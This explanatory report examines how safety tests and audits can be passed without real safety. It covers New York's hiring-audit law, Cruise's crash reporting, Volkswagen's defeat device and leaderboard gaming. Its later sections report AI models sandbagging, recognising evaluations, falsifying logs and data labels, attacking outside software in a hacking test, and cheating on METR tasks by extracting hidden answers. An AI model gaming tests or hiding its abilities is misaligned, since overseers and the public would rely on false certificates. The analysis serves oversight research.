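Employers in New York City could avoid a bias audit by deciding that they did not need one. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool (such as software that scores or ranks candidates) unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

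An independent auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the rate at which the software selects members of that group by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law requires employers to disclose the ratios but sets no minimum, so the audit doesn't certify anything. However, under federal practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so publishing one may give evidence to someone who wants to sue the employer.

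*Null Compliance* (2024) tried to measure how many employers obeyed. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers checked what the students found and confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit.

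The researchers could not tell whether the other 95 per cent had broken the law. The law covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law may therefore cover only one of two employers that use identical software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer without a published audit may have no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be withholding a bad result.

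The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Nobody knew how many employers in New York should have commissioned an audit, whereas the authority in the invented example of one hundred applicants knew how many systems were submitted and how many passed.

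The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began. The rules also let employers leave out any group that made up less than 2 per cent of the data, which removed 20 per cent of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

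The fine for not publishing an audit is up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client with a bad audit to keep it private and risk the fine.

This is good but only circumstantial evidence that employers publish selectively. The employer that took down its audit may have stopped using the software. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, the search took place only a few months after enforcement began, and the students could not see notices that employers email to applicants. The law also had at least one effect of the kind its drafters wanted. One company told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City.

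The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In findings published in December 2025, the Comptroller judged the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Cornell students could not classify these cases either.

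RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, reports that the department looked at 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found 17 potential ones. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but the difference suggests that the department missed problems that a closer review could find. Its enforcement depended on complaints, and few job applicants can complain about software that they do not know has screened them. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

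### Cruise's driverless permits

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, already had its permits before its most serious problems with regulators. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved an expansion of its driverless passenger service in August 2023. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had issued separate permits for testing and deployment, which it could suspend if the company misrepresented safety information. Federal rules also required written reports of what happened before, during and after a crash.

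On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission. That day, staff briefed the DMV, the mayor's office and NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, without mentioning the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let the "video speak for itself", assuming that officials would ask about anything they noticed. In all three meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and staff did not tell them what they might have missed.

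Luu, who published detailed notes on the full report, quotes internal messages sent after the DMV meeting. In one, an employee called it a "bigger concern" that no regulator had "really clued in" to the car's second movement. Another employee wrote that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

The DMV wrote in its suspension order (California DMV, 2023) that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and General Motors, concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw. A staff declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) says that Cruise did not mention the dragging or offer a video in its phone call on 3 October, but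 Cruise employees say that Cruise offered one and the commission declined it.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of 3 October, and about an hour later filed a crash report that omitted the dragging. The ten-day report omitted it again. According to Luu, a paralegal prepared that report, and nobody had told them to add the missing facts. Cruise described the dragging in its 30-day report, after General Motors had urged it to be more thorough. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* records the company's later admission that it had provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation.

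The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the safety of the vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds, so the company might have lost its permits even if it had been candid. Three financial penalties followed:

- Cruise paid the Public Utilities Commission $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The company had originally offered $75,000, and a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission had asked why it should not pay more.
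- It agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA, which also required regular reports on its operations and software updates. Cruise had by then amended four reports on other crashes as well.
- It agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024, as part of a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

Together these come to about $2.1 million. The suspension probably cost Cruise much more, since it could no longer run its driverless service in California and made large job cuts after the suspension and a recall.

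The evidence shows that Cruise knew about the dragging, which bore directly on its permits, but left it out of two required reports and kept operating for three weeks. It doesn't show that Cruise cheated to get those permits, and the evidence of a plan to hide the dragging is mixed. A company determined to conceal it is unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA within hours. On the same day, Cruise also showed the video, without technical problems, to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, whose officials noticed the second movement and asked about it.

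### How the three cases compare

Only Cruise made a statement that prosecutors could show was false. A Chinese provider that trains its model on its own test questions can report every percentage truthfully, and a New York employer that decides the law does not cover its software need not report anything. Penalties for false reports would therefore do little to stop companies from preparing for a known test or interpreting a law's scope in their own favor, even though both can leave the public no better protected than before.

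The authorities also lacked different kinds of information. Chinese officials receive a file from every provider that applies, but the provider designed the measurements in it. New York's officials had no list of the employers that the law covered. *Null Compliance* recommends that such laws cover any software that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers post their audits in one common repository. In the Cruise case, the company already had the decisive evidence. NHTSA discovered the omission by asking for the video and comparing it with the written report, a check that takes little effort wherever raw records exist.

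Routine paperwork reviews revealed little in any of these cases. Most of what the public knows comes from a writer posing as a customer, a class of students, state auditors who repeated the city's work, and an agency that happened to tell the DMV what it had seen. The evidence is also much more detailed for some cases than for others. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people about the aftermath of a single crash, while outsiders have little more than a list entry for most of the 6,000 filings in China.

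## How can a developer pass a test without making the system safe?

A developer can get an unsafe system through a safety test without fabricating any results. A score applies to one version of a system, tested under certain conditions and on certain questions, and the developer often helps choose all three. The table sorts the ways of passing by what the developer falsifies.

| What is falsified | How the unsafe system passes | Trace it can leave |
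|---|---|---|
| Object | The laboratory tests one version and the public gets another | The released version scores differently on the same test |
| Conditions | The system behaves well only under test | Measurements in ordinary use are worse than in the laboratory |
| Preparation | The developer trains the system on the test questions or near copies | The score drops on new questions about the same subject |
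| Selection | The developer reports the best of many runs or variants | There are more tests than reported results, and the score drops on a repeat |
| Scope | The test leaves out the risky uses | Failures turn up in uses that nobody tested |
| Effort | The testers barely try to bring out a dangerous ability | A more thorough test of the same version finds much more |

A developer can combine several of these, and most of the traces can also have innocent causes.

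### Conditions: Volkswagen's test mode

The best-documented case of falsified conditions comes from car emissions. In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began to design a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pollutants that harm health. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those in charge realised they could not build a car that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the test.

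In the official emissions test, a car drives in place on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 sold in the United States had such software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

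The laboratory readings were accurate, but Volkswagen hid why they didn't reflect emissions in ordinary driving. When car parts began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars spent less time in that mode, and told regulators that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

The scheme was exposed by research into whether diesel cars could be clean in everyday use, not by a search for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to answer that question for European governments. It hired a centre at West Virginia University to drive three European diesels around California with portable measuring equipment. In its slides, the centre writes that serendipity "played a major role", and that it received about $69,000 after proposing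 a budget of about $194,000 (CAFEE, 2019).

California's regulator also tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory. The results below come from ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, except for the legal limit of 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre, which comes from a chart caption on the UBC Wiki.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km (pass) | 15 to 35 times the limit |
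| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km (pass) | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly routes |

Per kilometre, the Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

The ICCT reported the results to the California and federal regulators and alerted Volkswagen. For the next 18 months, the company gave officials data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults, while the regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen first denied using such software, then admitted it in September 2015 (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

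The delay shows that a gap between laboratory and road emissions is, by itself, weak evidence of cheating. Diesel vehicles in many countries emit more NOx than laboratory tests predict, and a study described by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) attributes 76 per cent of the worldwide excess to trucks and buses. Even without cheating software, an engine can run dirtier in conditions that the test does not cover. The road study gave regulators good reason to investigate, but they still had to establish that software was responsible.

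In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The penalties and settlements total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each car. The company estimates its total costs at more than €30 billion, according to the German broadcaster DW.

In 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years and the other for two years and seven months. The verdict is not final. Another trial, against six former managers and employees, opened more than eleven years after the diesel scandal broke and has court dates until December 2028, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

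### Object: two versions of Llama 4

Submitting a different version of the model from the one released takes less engineering. Meta did this in April 2025 with Llama 4, a family of downloadable models, on Chatbot Arena. The site ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a question and choose between answers from two anonymous models. The ranking doesn't measure safety and no permit depends on it, but Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that it influences how people judge billions of dollars of investment.

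Meta's entry in the LMArena ranking briefly placed second among all the models, according to Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026). The entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the Maverick model that Meta had released. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the entry gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it, although that figure rests on a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

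Meta had a partial defence, because the model's name included the word "experimental" and the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was openly critical of Meta by then, but his account fits what LMArena had already published.

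LMArena could check because Meta had published the other version. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders have to take its word for which version is answering.

### Is there an AI equivalent of a defeat device?

American law calls equipment like Volkswagen's a "defeat device", and Ferrara argues that AI systems can contain them too. He proposes a test with three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

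- *Discriminator*: some property π of the input is more or less common in the test than in use, so that P(π) differs between the two.
- *Swap*: the system's behaviour depends on π, and neither the system nor its operator has declared this.
- *Gap*: on the stated criterion, the system's average score is higher in the test than in use.

The definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not anyone intended the result. Ferrara includes a model that has memorised benchmark questions, one that feigns agreement with its training, and one that hides its abilities from monitors. He excludes a general loss of quality on unfamiliar inputs, and a safety filter that refuses a request, since the filter conceals nothing.

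Ferrara uses this scheme to class 30 published cases, 11 as engineered and 19 as emergent, meaning that a model picked up the behaviour in training without anyone building it in. The paper reports no new experiments, and he has not yet validated the detection method he proposes.

The closest match to Volkswagen is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody deliberately trains into a model. In both cases, the switch is inside a single product. Llama 4, which Ferrara uses to open his paper, matches less well because no software recognised a test. Ferrara gets around this by treating the routing of the Arena's questions to the experimental version as the trigger, which makes Meta's choice of what to submit part of the system. The equivalent in the car industry would be to send the laboratory a specially tuned car. An investigator would then compare two cars, whereas Volkswagen's investigators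 had to compare the same car in two places.

The three conditions also apply to developers who have done nothing dishonest, such as the well-meaning developer in the earlier example, whose model refuses dangerous questions only in English. English is more common in the test than in use, the model's behaviour depends on it, nobody has declared this, and the refusal rate is higher under test. The language of a question is a property of the input, but Ferrara would presumably call this an incidental shift and exclude it, on the grounds that no property of the input drives the change.

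His definition is also narrower than the EPA's legal definition of a defeat device, which covers anything that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emissions controls, whether or not it detects a test. Regulators can use such a broad definition because the law requires particular controls. The AI laws and bills described so far mostly require documents, assessments and audits, so there is often no required safeguard for a developer to disable.

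Chatbot use is also harder to compare with test results than car emissions are. NOx is measured in grams per kilometre both on the road and in the laboratory, but a chatbot's ordinary use consists of millions of unlike conversations, and somebody has to decide which are comparable to the test questions. The analogy is useful for directing attention to the difference between test and use, but meeting Ferrara's conditions does not establish that anybody cheated.

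### Selection: the best of five

A developer can also raise a score without changing the system by measuring it several times and reporting the best result. Suppose the developer has five equally defensible ways of measuring, such as five random samples of questions, and the results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation σ of 0.04. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of *n* results exceeds the true value by *c*ₙσ on average, where *c*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For five draws *c*ₙ is about 1.163, so reporting the highest result adds about 1.163 × 0.04 ≈ 0.047 on average.

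That can decide whether a system passes. In the next table, an invented system has a true score of 0.87 and needs 0.90.

| Number of measurements | Average gain from reporting the highest | Chance that at least one reaches 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.047 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.062 | 92% |
| 27 | 0.080 | 99.9% |

Reporting the average of the five results would add nothing. The gain from reporting the best one is smaller when the measurements share some of their error. If each pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5, the gain is about 0.033.

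### Twenty-seven private variants

Shortly after the argument about Llama 4, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many variants privately on Chatbot Arena, without having to publish the scores. They collected samples of the Arena's comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

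The researchers also tried it themselves, submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

LMArena disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

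- The scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise.
- Private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.
- Any company may test as many variants as the Arena has capacity for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024.
- Helping companies to find their best model is a proper use of a benchmark.

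LMArena is right that the intervals overlap, but the overlap doesn't rebut the main charge, because a company exploits noise when it reports its best result. The intervals were roughly 21 points either way. If they are 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and by the formula above the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The paper's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while its description of the simulation gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and the result depends almost entirely on that spread. Singh and colleagues also did not have the scores of Meta's private variants. They showed that Meta could pick a lucky result, but not how much it gained or whether its Llama 4 entry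 was the highest-scoring variant.

LMArena's best argument is that people keep voting on the Arena after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. LMArena also planned to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release, if its maker had tested more than 10 variants at once. A safety test before a permit usually happens once, so a lucky score would stay on the certificate until somebody repeated the test.

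LMArena's defence of choosing the best model is sound to the extent that the variants really differ. If the variants' true scores have variance *V*, the measurement errors have variance *E*, and both are normally distributed, the share of the winner's expected advantage that is real is *V*/(*V* + *E*). That share is zero for identical copies and half when *V* equals *E*. Testing ten versions and choosing the safest is therefore useful, provided that the developer releases that version and the authority knows that there were ten.

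If a certificate doesn't state how many tests were run, it looks the same as one based on a single test. The evidence is in the testers' records. Singh and colleagues could reconstruct part of it only because the Arena shows its anonymous models to the public.

### Preparation: training on the test

Private testing also let the companies collect the questions that Arena visitors asked. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

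"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on the value of training with data from Chatbot Arena. It compared versions of a model trained with the same budget but different amounts of Arena data, using ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions like those Arena visitors ask. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training mix, the model won 49.9 per cent, while its results on other tasks improved little.

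LMArena objects that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to the Arena, where people vote. But ArenaHard may be the closer comparison for a safety certificate, because safety tests, like ArenaHard, often use fixed questions and automated marking.

The experiment shows that training on near copies can more than double a result. It doesn't show that any company did this to mislead, and a model that has learned from real users' questions may genuinely please those users more. Test questions can also get into the training data by accident, which Ferrara calls "engineered (incidental)".

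A model that has seen the test questions in training usually scores high on them but not on new questions that test the same skill. One of the studies in Ferrara's list found this pattern in models that had seen benchmark questions in training. As with the Chinese filing test, the authority can detect this only if it has questions that the developer does not have.

### Scope: leaving out the risky uses

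The BMW in the American road study shows how much a test can miss when it leaves out one kind of use. The car met the limit on motorways and in towns but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly routes. This is not evidence that BMW cheated. But the car would have passed a test without hills, and a manufacturer that knew about the problem would have had good reason to be content with such a test.

New York City's hiring law is a documented case of companies helping to set the scope of AI audits. Employers could decide that the law did not cover them, and could exclude small groups from the audits they published. Even if they had honest reasons, the published audits left out some of the software and some of the people it evaluated.

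Under the AI Act, a provider could get a similar result by describing its system's intended purpose narrowly. If it describes a chatbot as a tool for drafting office letters, the assessment may not cover the medical questions customers ask the chatbot.

Test results alone won't reveal that the scope was too narrow, because the tests may all be sound. The gap can be found by comparing the list of tested uses with records of how customers use the system, or by noticing that accidents cluster in uses missing from the list. Even then, the developer may not have foreseen those uses. Internal documents or advertising promoting them would be stronger evidence that it did.

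### Effort: when a low score is a pass

Some safety tests check for a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, so the developer wants a low score. The result depends on elicitation, the effort made during a test to bring out the most a model can do. A tester who gives the model few attempts, little time and no suitable tools may truthfully report that the ability did not appear. A developer can also get a lower score by running the test several times and reporting only the lowest result. In the earlier example, the lowest of the five results would be about 0.047 too low on average.

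Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether by a model or by the people who present it. Ferrara cites experiments in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on tests of dangerous abilities while staying competent at other tasks. These experiments show that a low score can conceal an ability, but they don't show a developer misleading a regulator. Some models may also underperform without the developer's instruction if they recognise the test.

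An unusually low score on dangerous tasks from an otherwise capable model is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence of gaming, because a developer that honestly removed dangerous material from the training data would see the same result.

A much higher score from a second, more determined team is stronger evidence, provided that both teams tested the same version. It doesn't show whether the original testers were dishonest or merely short of time and money. The records of the original test can help settle this, since they show how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how long the testers worked. An investigator could compare them with the developer's preparations for a benchmark on which it wanted a high score, and ask the developer to explain any large difference, such as months spent on the benchmark and an afternoon on the danger test.

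## What if the model itself recognises the test?

A certificate can be wrong even if the developer submits the version it will release, the auditor tests it thoroughly, and both report exactly what they saw. The model may behave better when its input looks like a test, underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or earn its score by exploiting how it is scored. A developer that tunes a system to the test conditions, as Volkswagen did, knows the result is misleading, but when the model's own behaviour skews the result, possibly nobody knows.

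Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers mostly measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes sandbagging by the model itself as concealing its true capabilities.

Words like "recognises" and "conceals" suggest an intention, which no test observes. Testers have to infer it from evidence such as a sentence in the chain of thought, or a lower score under one instruction than under another. A model may also score low without planning to. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, so that the model underperforms in the test but still has the ability.

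### Awareness can grow without training for it

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tracked evaluation awareness in OpenAI's model o3 during a stage of training that rewarded it for solving hard problems, before its safety training began. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 mentioned an alignment test (a test of whether a model deceives people or oversteps its instructions) in its chain of thought in 2 per cent of such tests early in the stage and 20.6 per cent later, although the training had included no alignment tests. The figure stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not begun to mention alignment tests everywhere.

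One of these tests resembles a permit with a danger threshold. Testers tell the model in the prompt that a score above a certain level will block its deployment. In a reversed version, a score below that level blocks it. During training, reasoning about the test increased only in the version that gave the model a reason to score low. The released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of runs of this test, compared with 1.7 per cent at the end of the earlier stage. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment were at least part of the motive, but says the chain of thought does not directly show why the model misbehaved. A law that blocks the release of dangerous models would create the same incentive, even if no tester stated it in the prompt.

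Another test checks whether a model will falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that training stage and release, the share of runs with misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the share in which the model reasoned about who might be checking or grading it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped putting its thoughts about being checked into words, and the result would look equally good on a certificate in both cases.

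### What the system cards of 2026 report

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's card.

| Model | Tester and test | Signs of awareness | Comparison |
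|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | 16% of samples | 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute, sabotage of safety research | 3.2% and 9% in two tests | None given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort | 27.7% for GPT-5.5, at the lower of the two efforts |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
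| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, main behavioural tests | About 29% of transcripts, judged from internal activity | None given |

The rows don't form a trend. GPT-5.5 scored 43 per cent in one of Apollo's comparisons and 27.7 per cent in the other, so the score depends heavily on the tests, settings and model version. Two measures of one model can also conflict. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's card for that model reports more voiced awareness than in its recent predecessors, but another of the company's measures pointed the other way. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls voiced awareness "significantly higher than in prior models".

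A low figure is also ambiguous. Apollo cautioned that its 16 per cent might reflect a model that was less aware of the test, or one whose awareness was harder to see. The notes on Mythos Preview suggest that the second can happen. Anthropic looked for awareness in the model's internal activity as well as in its words. It found awareness only in the internal activity in 6.5 per cent of conversational turns, while the model voiced it in 1.1 per cent. A tester who read only the text would have missed about six cases in seven, leaving aside another 9.4 per cent of turns that were unclear. Anthropic nevertheless considered the overall rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably full understanding of the model's behaviour.

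In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model's chain of thought had become less useful for catching misbehaviour, but says its alignment tests still made it confident in releasing the model. Apollo, which ran some of the outside tests, found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence in either direction, because the model's awareness of being tested was so high and Apollo had only three days. OpenAI itself suggests treating such results like those of a model that has seen the test questions in training.

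### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can mention a test and still behave as it would have anyway. This is the best objection to reading much into the figures above, and some of the evidence supports it. During o3's training, misbehaviour stayed high or rose in many of the alignment tests while the model reasoned more and more about how it would be graded.

A model that recognises tests could appear to misbehave much less often than it does. Suppose it misbehaves in a share *m* of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of test runs. If recognition is equally likely in every kind of run, the measured rate of misbehaviour is *m*(1 − *a*). That is about half the true rate when *a* is 50.6 per cent and a hundredth of it when *a* is 99 per cent.

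In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Astra were really as prone to this as Sol and behaved well only when it recognised the test, it would have had to recognise it in 99.5 per cent of runs. The voiced awareness that Apollo measured is far too low for that, so either Astra is better behaved on this task or most of its awareness is silent. (Apollo's percentages also cover all six of its test environments, and the rate in this one may be different.)

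OpenAI's replay of 54,218 past coding tasks supports the same conclusion. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model said it suspected a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags. The awareness that the models voiced therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although awareness they didn't voice still could.

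Other results show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI says that recognition affected how often the released o3 misbehaved. Anthropic checked this more directly in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signs of recognition. Some kinds of misbehaviour then rose modestly and others changed little, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, tested 11 downloadable models and flagged risky behaviour at rates between 14.45 and 72.72 per cent, with newer generations doing much better. They suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. That's plausible, but better safety training would produce the same pattern.

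Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK institute put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its chain of thought that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, the test is much weaker evidence of danger in real use. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

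The objection therefore applies to anyone who treats an awareness rate as a rate of deception. But it doesn't make a certificate reliable, because the authority needs to know how the model behaves in use, and a model that often recognises tests could behave better or worse in use than it did when tested.

### One model, three scores

A model can also exploit the scoring without any sign that it has recognised a safety test. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, set out to measure its "50% time horizon" on software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

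METR defines cheating only by what a model does, which can be exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI suggests that the cause may be training for persistence and better instruction-following, and METR notes that the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

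How testers count such runs can change the result considerably. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if testers count cheating as failure, 60 per cent if they discard the five cheating runs, and 80 per cent if they count cheating as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate drops to 50 per cent, so these tasks lie beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

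Suppose a law grants a permit only to models with a time horizon below 24 hours. The threshold is hypothetical, but the estimates are METR's.

| How METR scores the cheating runs | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval | Permit if the best estimate must be below 24 hours | Permit if the whole interval must be below 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No |
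| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No | No |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | No | No |

With the same runs, the same model would get a permit or be refused one depending on a scoring rule that a legislature would probably never think to write down. The outcome also depends on the burden of proof. If the authority could refuse a permit only when the whole interval lay above 24 hours, Sol would pass both under METR's standard method and with the cheating runs left out.

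METR's standard method suits a benchmark on which developers want a high score, because it denies them credit for cheating. On a danger test it favours the applicant, because each run marked as a failure brings the model closer to its permit. A model that could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut looks less capable than it is. Counting shortcuts as successes can make a model look more capable than it is, because an answer obtained by cheating doesn't show that the model can do the work. Excluding those runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

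METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's summary in the system card links to the post and reports the cheating but gives none of the three figures.

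Sol's cheating looked less unusual in the UK institute's hacking tests, where the model attempted to cheat in 12 per cent of runs, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (15 per cent). METR also took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers could not rule this out before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

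### Can testers catch a model that underperforms?

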